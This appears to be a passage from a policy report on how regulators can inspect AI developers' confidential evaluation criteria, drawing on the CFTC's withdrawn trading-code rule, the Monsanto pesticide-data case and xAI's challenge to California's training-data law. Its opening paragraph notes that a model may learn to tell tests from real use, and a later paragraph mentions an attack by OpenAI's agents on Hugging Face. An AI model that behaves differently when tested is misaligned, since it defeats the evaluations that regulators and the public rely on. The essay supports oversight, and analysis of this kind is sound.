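Self-declaration can also fail when a model recognises a test. Volkswagen could have declared its test-detecting software, because its engineers wrote it. But an AI model may learn during training to tell tests from real use without anyone programming it to, so its developer can honestly declare every rule it knows of and still omit this one. Regulators therefore need tests that a model is less likely to recognise. The Euro 7 draft takes this approach with cars by leaving the list of test variations open, so that manufacturers can't predict them.

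Independent testing is harder to arrange for AI, though. The West Virginia researchers needed a car and measuring equipment, but not Volkswagen's permission. Anyone who wants to test an unreleased AI model, or a version that doesn't refuse requests, needs the developer's cooperation unless the law compels access, as it does in the EU.

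## Automated trading: the failed US plan to inspect source code

In most futures trading, automated programs watch the market and decide when to buy or sell. Their source code, the instructions that programmers write, contains trading firms' secret rules for making those decisions. In 2015, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that supervises American futures markets, proposed a rule that would have required firms to keep this code open to inspection without a subpoena. The CFTC softened the plan in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020.

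### Why officials wanted the code

In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow Jones share index lost and recovered 1,000 points within 20 minutes, according to Crowell & Moring's *Flash Crash Fears Subvert Trade Secret Protection of Source Code* (2016). Staff of the CFTC and of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the stock market, attributed much of the fall to a single large order to sell futures. Each minute, the program executing the order aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders then passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

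Market data show the sales but not the rule behind them. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, therefore called access to source code the most important provision of the proposal. The CFTC said in its revised plan, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), that it wanted code to be available when it had to investigate disruptions and other significant market events.

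However, officials had published the 9% rule by September 2010, using their existing powers, and one sentence was enough to explain it. Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a coding error, is the better example for the CFTC. A firm can only describe what it believes its code does, so its description will leave out a mistake it hasn't noticed.

### From open inspection to a vote

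The 2015 proposal covered all code a firm used in live trading, including every change, according to Katten's *Proposed CFTC Regulation To Impact Algorithmic Trading and Traders*. Firms would have to keep the code for five years under the CFTC's general rule on business records, which are open to "any representative" of the agency or the Justice Department. The commissioners voted unanimously to publish the proposal for comment, but the source code clause met fierce opposition. All four witnesses at a House Agriculture Committee hearing in July 2016 called the clause unprecedented (Delta Strategy Group's *House Ag Committee Hearing* (2016)).

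The CFTC replied that some critics had misread the clause, and that it had never meant to collect everyone's code in a central store or inspect it routinely. Its November 2016 revision wrote most of these limits into the proposed rule.

| | 2015 proposal | 2016 revision |
|---|---|---|
| What firms must keep | Code and a record of each material change | Code, including settings and parameters; change records and activity logs, if the firm already produces them |
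| Who can demand it | Any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department | The CFTC's commissioners, by a vote |
| Form of the demand | A request | A subpoena, or a "special call" for market oversight |
| Firms covered | Thousands, by some commenters' estimates | About 120, by the CFTC's estimate |

A special call is a demand for information that the CFTC's surveillance staff had long been able to issue on their own. The commissioners would have to approve each special call for source code. An official could then arrange to read the code at the firm, have it delivered on a computer without a network connection, or transfer it to the CFTC's secure systems. A CFTC employee who disclosed a trade secret could lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

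### What a subpoena adds

The revision passed by two votes to one. Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo, who had voted to publish the first version despite serious doubts, now dissented. He accepted that the CFTC could already obtain code with a subpoena, but objected that a special call gave the owner no say.

A firm that thinks a CFTC subpoena goes too far can refuse to comply, and the agency then has to persuade a federal judge to enforce it. The firm can dispute the scope, timing and manner of disclosure. WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015) noted that firms and the CFTC often negotiated the conditions under which firms released code and the agency held it.

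The CFTC answered that subpoenas are for investigating suspected violations, while its surveillance staff might need to understand an unusual event in which nobody had broken the law. Giancarlo replied that a special call would be no faster than a subpoena, because both required a vote of the commissioners. The rule did not stop the surveillance staff from passing code to the enforcement division, which could then avoid the subpoena process.

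He was probably right about speed, but the precedent he cited weakens his argument. To show how easily the CFTC could get a subpoena, he pointed to *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), in which the Supreme Court held that a demand need only be within the agency's authority, reasonably definite and reasonably relevant. Judges applying that test will seldom refuse. A subpoena therefore helps a firm mainly by letting it bargain over who reads the code and where, and a regulation could guarantee those terms without involving a court.

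The two sides also disagreed about whether source code was like other business records. Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, compared it to the records that human traders had always had to show, and said "nobody should be able to hide behind their machines". Giancarlo (2015) had argued in *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* that ordinary records show what a firm holds or has held, whereas code shows what it will buy and sell when certain events occur. A rival with the code could trade ahead of the firm. Bill Harts of the Modern Markets Initiative, a trade group, wrote that for automated trading firms "stealing the source code is stealing the company" (Harts, in *A “Source” of Serious Concern*).

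A frontier developer's decision rule also applies to future cases, but a rival would gain little from reading it, as explained earlier. A technique for getting the best performance from a model is more like trading code, because a rival could use it immediately.

Giancarlo also warned that other countries would copy the CFTC. The US government had opposed Chinese demands for American companies' source code, and he thought the rule would make a mockery of that position. This argument is weaker for AI evaluations, because the European Commission can already demand American developers' criteria regardless of US policy.

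### The withdrawal

Giancarlo became the CFTC's acting chairman in January 2017, and the proposal went no further. In June 2020, under his successor Heath Tarbert, the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw it. They also decided, in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020), not to pursue any rule that would make firms hand over source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the proposal a "likely unconstitutional" overreach.

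At the same time, the CFTC proposed three general principles for exchanges, which it adopted that December. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, subject all electronic orders to risk controls, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Tarbert argued that exchanges understand these risks better than the agency, and that a list of controls written in 2015 would already have been out of date.

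The two dissenters thought the CFTC had dropped too much of its old plan. Dan Berkovitz conceded that parts of the plan "may have been a bridge too far" but valued its attempt to identify the sources of risk. Rostin Behnam complained that the new principles were three sentences long, left their key terms undefined and didn't seem to require anything that exchanges weren't already doing. California's law on AI frameworks is open to a similar complaint because it specifies which topics developers must cover but not what standard they must meet.

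Source code was only one reason for the withdrawal, as firms had also fought the plan's registration requirement and its detailed list of risk controls. But the code clause attracted some of the angriest opposition, and it was withdrawn along with measures that had much more support. Harts, for example, backed almost everything else in the plan. A legislator who wants AI developers to disclose their decision rules might therefore do better with a clause that covers only the rules and excludes model code and weights.

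### Code or a description of it

Some critics said officials would learn little from code. Two witnesses in Congress, one from a trading firm and one from a software supplier, argued that code is hard to interpret and that a program's trades depend on much besides its code. Participants in a CFTC meeting with the industry suggested that officials might also need activity logs. The CFTC agreed and added logs to the revised rule.

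An AI developer's decision rule is much easier to read than trading code, so a regulator has little reason to accept a summary of it. But the regulator also needs the test log, because the rule alone doesn't show whether testers followed it. Suppose the rule allows five attempts at each hacking task, but the log shows that testers gave up on every unsolved task after three. The hypothetical model described earlier would then have scored 49% instead of 67%, and missed a 50% threshold that it should have reached.

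The CFTC's definition of source code included a trading program's settings and parameters. An AI law should define "decision rule" just as broadly. Otherwise, a developer could disclose the sentence "the model reaches the threshold if it solves half the tasks" but withhold the number of attempts by keeping it in a configuration file.

The CFTC's plan also had a gap that an AI law could easily repeat. Firms had to keep change records and logs only if they already produced them in the ordinary course of business. Under a similar clause, an AI developer that never wrote down its decision rule would have nothing to keep, so the law would have to require it to write the rule down.

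The other gap concerned software from outside suppliers. The revised rule would have made trading firms responsible for producing their suppliers' code, although the suppliers had said they wouldn't give it to their customers. A frontier developer has the same problem when it relies on an outside evaluator's private test. Placing the duty on whoever holds the test would be simpler.

A regulator can also ask for only the important numbers. Under the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), firms would have sent exchanges an annual report with the exact settings of their risk controls, such as the maximum size of an order. The 2016 revision replaced this report with a yearly certificate of compliance. The original report would be the better model for AI, because a certificate that a developer has followed its rule doesn't disclose the rule itself.

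### Routine access or access for cause

Massad said the CFTC had never sought code "as a routine matter", Markets Media reported. Trading firms change their programs constantly, and officials could not have read all the code from 120 firms. The agency did not need to ask for code in advance because a market disruption is visible within minutes, and it could then ask the firms involved for theirs.

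Waiting for a reason to ask works less well for AI evaluations. Some failures are just as visible, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. But if a developer wrongly concludes that a model can't help with biological weapons, there may be no sign of the mistake, and so no reason for a regulator to ask, until someone uses the model to make such a weapon, which would be too late.

Routine access is also less burdensome for AI because there are only a few frontier developers, and each releases a few models a year. A regulator could receive every decision rule before the model's release, as the AI Office does from developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice. It could ask for tasks and complete logs only when something in the rule or the results looked wrong. The developer would then rarely disclose its most valuable material, and a requirement that senior officials approve each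 of these requests, like the CFTC's vote, would do little harm.

If a developer could make the regulator go to court for the documents, the model might be on the market before the judge ruled. A law could let the developer challenge the request but delay the release until the regulator had the documents. The developer would then have little to gain from a weak objection.

### Whether agencies can keep secrets

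Giancarlo thought it "absurd" to suggest that the CFTC would keep code secure without specific safeguards. By 2016 he had a list of security failures at other agencies. Hackers had breached the networks of two bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Federal Reserve. The Office of Personnel Management had lost 21.5 million personnel records. A former employee of a third bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives before retiring and later couldn't find them. Giancarlo added that the CFTC's own special calls had led to inadvertent disclosures.

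The list shows that agencies have weak security, but he didn't name a company that lost a trade secret in any of these breaches. Massad said the CFTC had protected the source code it obtained in the past.

Two other intrusions are more relevant, because the agencies held companies' confidential information. In 2016, hackers exploited a flaw in EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings, and took earnings results that companies had submitted but not yet announced. In charges brought in January 2019, the SEC alleged that traders made at least $4.1 million by trading on these results before at least 157 announcements between May and October 2016. The SEC had detected the intrusion in 2016 but didn't disclose it until September 2017. Investors on the other side of the trades bore most of the losses. The companies lost no lasting secret, because they were about to publish the results.

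The second intrusion, in late 2020, hit the European Medicines Agency, which was then assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines. The attackers accessed documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted about their vaccine, and some of the stolen material appeared online in January 2021. The agency said the attackers had altered some of the correspondence before publishing it, in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. The attack didn't delay the agency's review, and no public evidence has emerged that a competitor used the documents to copy a vaccine.

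Both cases support Giancarlo's view that an agency with valuable files attracts thieves. Neither shows a company losing its competitive position, which was what trading firms feared, although a rival that had learned something useful would be unlikely to disclose it. The cases also don't show how often such leaks happen, and there is no known count of trade secrets leaked by regulators. Giancarlo cited a ranking that placed government agencies last in cybersecurity, behind 17 private industries, but it compared their defences, not their losses of company secrets.

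The SEC case suggests that thieves could trade on an AI regulator's unpublished findings, a danger that has little to do with trade secrets. A finding that a model has reached a threshold could delay its release, so anyone who stole the finding before publication could bet against the shares of the developer or its partners. The European case suggests that thieves could also publish a doctored test result to make a safe model look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe. A regulator could guard against that by publishing a digest of each document it receives, using the hash method described earlier, so that the developer could later prove which version was genuine.

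### Copies or a visit

The risk of a leak grows with the number of copies and how long agencies keep them. Suppose, for illustration, that each agency has a 2% chance per year of a breach that exposes a given file, and that breaches are independent. If three agencies keep the file for five years, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%. If each deletes it after a month, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Giancarlo had similarly asked for a promise that the CFTC would return all code once it finished its review.

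If officials read the file on the firm's premises, the agency doesn't hold a copy, but the inspector's work is harder. An official who reads developer A's rule in one office and developer B's in another, perhaps without taking notes, will struggle to compare them. The official also depends on the developer to show the complete file, and can't return to it when new questions arise.

The regulator should usually hold a copy of a developer's decision rule, because the text is short, officials need to compare it with other developers' rules and with the same developer's next one, and a leak would do little commercial damage. It is better for officials to read private tasks and elicitation methods on the developer's premises or, as Massad suggested for trading code, on an offline computer in a secure room. An answer key on growing a pathogen should never be stored on an ordinary government server,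 because a leak could endanger the public. Officials who want to run their own secret tests may also need secure hardware.

A legislature should write whichever arrangement it chooses into the law. The CFTC described offline computers and on-site inspection in its explanation of the 2016 rule, but the rule itself let an official decide how firms had to produce their code. Giancarlo correctly objected that the text guaranteed firms neither protection. The CFTC could have answered this objection by adding a sentence or two to the rule, without giving up any access.

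## Pesticide data and AI training data: when disclosure takes property

In the United States, a developer required to reveal its evaluation criteria can argue that the law takes its property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. The argument is strongest against laws that make companies publish their secrets. No court is known to have applied it to evaluation criteria, but xAI is using it against a California law on training data.

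### Monsanto's data

Before a company can sell a pesticide in the United States, it must register the product with the EPA and submit test data on health, safety and the environment. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on such data. In 1978 Congress amended the pesticide law, FIFRA, and widened the EPA's power over companies' data, including trade secrets. The agency could use one company's data to assess a later applicant's product and disclose most health and safety data to the public. Monsanto sued, and a district court blocked these provisions. The EPA appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, which decided *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* in June 1984.

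The Court first asked whether the data were property. The Constitution doesn't create property rights, so the answer depended on the law of Missouri, where Monsanto had its headquarters. Missouri recognised trade secrets as property. As with other property, an owner can transfer a trade secret or put it in a trust, and it passes to the bankruptcy trustee if the owner goes bankrupt. But an owner who shows it to someone with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right. The Court held that the Fifth Amendment protected Monsanto's data to the extent that Missouri law treated them as trade secrets.

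American courts usually decide whether a regulation amounts to a taking by weighing the character of the government's action, its economic impact, and its interference with "reasonable investment-backed expectations", meaning what an owner could reasonably rely on when investing. In Monsanto's case, the third factor was decisive, and it depended on the law in force when the company submitted each set of data.

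| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Is it a taking to publish the data or use them for a competitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about how the EPA could use or disclose test data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not disclose data that it and the company considered trade secrets, or use them for another applicant without consent | Yes, if the data were trade secrets and the company did not receive adequate compensation through arbitration |
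| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could disclose most health and safety data, and use data for competitors on stated terms | No |

For the earliest data, an expectation of secrecy could rest only on the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that punishes federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority. The Court held that the Act guaranteed companies nothing, because Congress could always authorise disclosure later, and a company in such a closely regulated industry should have expected that it might. From October 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and could either accept them in exchange for a registration or keep its data and sell the product only abroad. The government had explicitly promised secrecy only between 1972 and 1978.

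Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (1984), in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company*, disagreed with the majority about the earliest data. She questioned why the 1972 law should create a stronger expectation of secrecy than the Trade Secrets Act, which already threatened officials with criminal penalties. Her objection is reasonable, since a company could well have felt protected by those penalties. But the majority's rule is easier for legislators to use, because they can control what companies may expect by deciding what to promise.

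### Why the law survived

The U.S. Supreme Court found "no constitutional infirmity" in the challenged provisions of the pesticide law and vacated the judgment that had blocked them. ELR's case summary, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), and a later brief by the U.S. Department of Justice also report that the Court upheld the provisions. Some accounts get this outcome wrong; Hattingh, for example, wrote that the Court struck down part of the law.

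The law survived because Monsanto could sue for compensation. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take property and pay for it afterwards. The Tucker Act lets a company bring a constitutional claim for compensation against the United States, and while that remedy exists, a court should not block a disclosure that Congress has authorised. The EPA could therefore publish even the data it had promised to keep secret, but the government might then owe Monsanto for the data's lost value.

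The district court had also seen no public benefit in disclosure, because it thought the EPA's registration of a product and the label on its container gave people all the assurance they needed. The Supreme Court left that judgement to Congress and added that disclosure lets outsiders check the agency's decisions. Outside checks matter for AI evaluations too, because a regulator that reads a developer's criteria in private can still misjudge them, as Germany's approval authority misjudged Volkswagen's temperature window.

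### Reading, reusing and publishing

Monsanto objected to the EPA publishing its data and using them to evaluate competitors' products. It did not object to officials reading the data to decide whether Monsanto's own products were safe, which is the kind of access a regulator needs to check an AI developer's verdict. According to the Supreme Court, the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, and the secret's economic value lies in the advantage it gives its owner over competitors. Officials who read a secret and keep it to themselves leave that advantage intact.

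Using one company's data to benefit a competitor is easier to overlook because the competitor doesn't have to see the data. If the EPA approves a rival's pesticide based on Monsanto's studies, the rival saves the cost of repeating them. Similarly, if developer A submits 500 private hacking tasks and an AI regulator runs them on developer B's model, B benefits from a test that A paid for, even if B never sees a task. A could claim compensation under *Monsanto* if the law had guaranteed that officials would use the tasks only to check A's own verdict. Comparing A's decision rule with B's is less of a problem, as long as officials don't tell B what A's rule is.

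A law on AI evaluations should therefore state from the start whether officials may reuse a developer's tests and who pays for them. Under the 1978 version of FIFRA, a company had ten years of exclusive use for data on new active ingredients. Competitors could use other data, and the exclusive data after those ten years, to support their own applications, but they had to offer compensation until 15 years after the data was submitted. An arbitrator set the amount if the companies couldn't agree. The periods would have to be much shorter for AI tests because they become outdated quickly.

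FIFRA also limited publication. The EPA could not reveal manufacturing processes unless disclosure was necessary to protect people or the environment from an unreasonable risk. It could not give data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. An AI law could similarly let researchers who don't work for a developer see some criteria, although it's hard to keep a document from rivals once many people have it.

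### Tobacco ingredients without a promise

In 1996, Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand, in descending order of quantity. The state could publish a list if there was a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that this "could reduce risks to public health" and the Attorney General advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies sued before handing over any lists. They had tried and failed to reverse-engineer one another's brands, and these lists would have made reverse-engineering much easier.

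The federal appeals court ruled for the companies in 2002, although its three judges split three ways, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2004) explained. Judge Torruella found in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly* (2002) that the wider legal tradition gave the companies a reasonable expectation of secrecy, even though nobody had promised it to them. Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets, and neither the federal government nor any other state he considered made companies publish a complete list of ingredients for each brand. Even food labels could refer to "flavoring" without naming every ingredient.

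He distinguished *Monsanto* by its timing. Monsanto had already submitted its earliest data without a promise of secrecy, whereas the tobacco companies were challenging the duty to submit. If they had first filed their lists under a law that allowed publication, they would have lost the right to object to publication. A developer that wants to challenge a disclosure law should therefore sue before it complies.

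For Torruella, the companies' expectation alone might not have been enough. He also considered that a brand such as Marlboro was worth billions of dollars and that publication would destroy the secrets completely. Massachusetts had to show only that publication "could" help public health, which he thought too little to justify the potential loss. Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result but thought the expectation alone decided the case. In his view, a state that publishes a secret has to pay for it, however good its reasons. The third judge, Kermit Lipez, used the same test as Torruella but would have upheld the law.

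The injunction was unusual because, under *Monsanto*, courts were supposed to leave such disputes to compensation claims. Torruella acknowledged this in a footnote but let the injunction stand because Massachusetts had not objected to it on appeal.

Torruella and Selya also rejected the argument that the companies had a free choice because they could stop selling in Massachusetts. Monsanto had received a registration and a period of exclusive use in return for its data, but Torruella considered permission to sell a legal product too ordinary a benefit for a state to demand trade secrets in exchange. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), which concerned a programme that took part of farmers' raisin crops. The Court wrote that "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack" to distinguish the case from *Monsanto*.

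A frontier model that might help someone build a weapon is more like a pesticide than like raisins. But American AI developers, like the tobacco companies, don't need a registration to release their products. A state could strengthen its position by giving developers something in return for disclosure, such as a licence or protection from some lawsuits.

The same tobacco companies gave Texas their ingredients by brand, also in descending order, and never challenged the requirement. Texas law prohibited the state from publishing lists that were trade secrets. Torruella suggested that Massachusetts might reach its health goals with a similar law, perhaps combined with one like Minnesota's. Minnesota made public the use of a few substances, such as arsenic and lead. An equivalent AI law would give officials the full evaluation criteria in confidence and publish only the parts that matter most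 for safety.

### Whether a right to redact becomes a promise

Hattingh fears that, because of these expectations, today's AI laws will make stricter ones harder to defend. If a state lets developers redact every trade secret, even those important for safety, they may come to expect that the law will always protect those secrets. If California later required them to publish their decision rules, a developer could argue that the state had encouraged it to expect secrecy and now owed it compensation for defeating that expectation. The tobacco ruling worries Hattingh because it shows that judges may find such an expectation without an explicit promise.

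Under *Monsanto* alone, the developer's argument would be fairly weak. Between 1972 and 1978, the law prohibited the EPA from disclosing data it held. The redaction clauses in California, New York and Illinois only let a developer leave passages out of its own publications, and do not address what a later law may require. Torruella's approach helps the developer more because he looked at how the law had treated similar secrets over time, so ten years of unchallenged redactions would be better evidence of a tradition than a single year.

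A legislature could reduce the risk by stating that the right to redact is not a promise of secrecy and that later laws may require disclosure. Hattingh's proposed public-interest exception would have a similar effect and would also limit redactions now. Neither is necessary if the later law only lets officials read the unredacted text in confidence, because developers would still have the secrecy from competitors that the redactions were meant to give them.

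### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

California's AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, tests these arguments on AI companies. Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems available to Californians must publish a high-level summary of the data they used. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, lists what the summary has to cover, including:

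- the general sources and characteristics of the data,
- their approximate size,
- whether they include copyrighted material or personal information,
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

The law applies to models released since January 2022, more than two years before Newsom signed it. Sokhansanj contrasts the law's duty to publish with SB 53's right to redact.

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, in December 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that a developer gains an advantage by finding good data that its rivals don't use, and that the law "hands competitors a roadmap". It called the law a taking on two grounds. Either the forced disclosure is automatically a taking, with no need to weigh anything, or it is one under the usual factors. xAI also claimed that the law compels speech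 and is unconstitutionally vague.

Before the court ruled, Sokhansanj thought the law's application to older models might help xAI, because the company could not have known of the duty when it built them. But OpenAI and Anthropic had already published general summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepted those, xAI would probably have to show why its summary would reveal more.

MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported that Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that xAI could bring the case, because California would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found the takings claim too abstract, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. xAI had to show that the information it would be forced to publish was a trade secret, and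 it had not identified its secrets specifically enough. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

The case remains open. Bernal wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning, but to get an injunction it had to show that it was likely to win. *When Courts Become the Regulator*, an article by the law firm Jones Walker, stresses that he did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

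Under his reasoning, a developer would find it hard to protect its evaluation criteria with a vague claim. It would have to identify each secret and its value to rivals, but it could do so confidentially because American courts can seal documents.

### Compelled speech and the appeal

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak. Under *Zauderer* (1985), a Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertisements, courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. xAI wants judges to confine that rule to preventing deceptive advertising or, failing that, to speech that proposes a commercial transaction. Sokhansanj warns that this narrower reading would threaten SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, along with many financial, environmental and health disclosures.

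Bernal did not find the speech claim likely to succeed either, and xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, California argued that the law covers only commercial speech, because it requires facts that help consumers choose between models (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). Several groups filed briefs supporting California. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) pointed out that xAI had already complied with the law without apparent harm to its business, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026) filed a brief with 28 scholars and civil society groups. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had argued for a relaxed standard of review, listed the briefing as ongoing in August (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). No Ninth Circuit ruling is known.

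Two of that court's earlier decisions support different conclusions. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), it rejected a general challenge to an Oregon law that makes drug companies report pricing information and lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), it sided with a social media company that challenged a California requirement to report how it defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges regarded those reports as opinions on controversial subjects.

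The number of attempts and the pass mark in a developer's evaluation criteria are facts, much like a drug's price. The developer's explanation of why it considers a risk acceptable is closer to an opinion, so a duty to publish it is more open to challenge. A duty to hand officials an existing test manual should be easier to defend, because the developer doesn't have to write or publish anything.

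### What stops an agency from passing secrets on

The Trade Secrets Act is the main federal rule on officials' secrecy. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Monsanto* that the Act covers official decisions to release information as well as leaks by individual employees. An agency's leaders therefore can't publish a company's secret unless another law authorises it.

The Trade Secrets Act doesn't apply to state officials, so protection for secrets given to a California or New York agency depends on state law. The Act is aimed at federal officers and employees, and may not cover outside experts an agency hires. FIFRA addressed that problem by adding its own criminal penalty, which also applies to contractors. An AI law that let a regulator appoint METR's researchers as inspectors should include a similar penalty that covers them. A company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, but since *Chrysler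 v. Brown* (1979) it has been able to ask a federal court to review an agency's decision to release its information.

The Freedom of Information Act creates a different risk, because anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. An exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, many courts held that commercial information companies had to submit was exempt only if its release would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court didn't decide whether the assurance is essential.

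This test suits a decision rule better than the definition of a trade secret does, because it doesn't depend on whether a rival would profit. The rule may qualify if the developer keeps it private and the regulator has promised to do the same. But under a 2016 law, agencies must usually foresee some harm to an interest that the exemption protects before withholding a record, and judges have disagreed about what that means for commercial information.

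The result is convenient for a regulator that wants developers to cooperate, but less so for the public. An agency could promise to keep every document secret, even those with no real commercial value, and then cite that promise to refuse disclosure requests. A statute could prevent this by listing what the agency may keep confidential and what it must publish, such as the threshold and the decision rule. As *Monsanto* shows, settling this before developers submit anything is much cheaper.

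### What no court has decided

These cases suggest that a law could require developers to show officials their evaluation criteria without taking the developers' property, provided that it binds the officials to secrecy and states what they may do with the material. The best evidence is that Monsanto accepted that the EPA would read its data, and the tobacco companies filed their lists in Texas without challenging that requirement. But because the companies didn't contest confidential disclosure, the courts didn't rule on it, and neither case settles whether compelling it is constitutional.

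A developer might base a challenge on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), which xAI also cites. The Supreme Court treated a Californian rule that let union organisers onto farms as an automatic taking, because it overrode the owners' right to exclude people. Selya had already favoured seriously considering automatic takings for trade secrets. A developer could compare an inspector who reads its test files to an organiser who walks onto a farm, but the comparison isn't very persuasive, because the Court also said that health and safety inspections generally aren't takings and gave pesticide inspections as an example. However, the Court was discussing inspections tied to a permit, licence or registration, which AI developers don't need. No court has decided whether that difference matters.

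Courts have also not decided whether a threshold or a decision rule can be a trade secret. The answer may matter less than the developers' lawyers suggest, because compensation depends on what the owner has lost. If a state published a limit of five attempts per task and a court ruled that this was a taking, the developer would still have to prove that the number had a market value. Publishing a private set of tasks could cost the state far more in compensation, which is another reason to publish rules and keep tasks confidential.

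A developer would be worse off after a leak than after an official publication. Takings claims generally require a legally authorised action, so if a regulator's employee sold a developer's test set, the developer probably couldn't demand compensation under the Fifth Amendment. A legislature could promise to compensate developers for leaks from the regulator. The promise would cost little if the regulator's security were good, and it would address the concern Giancarlo raised about trading code, that companies bear the risk of the government's carelessness.
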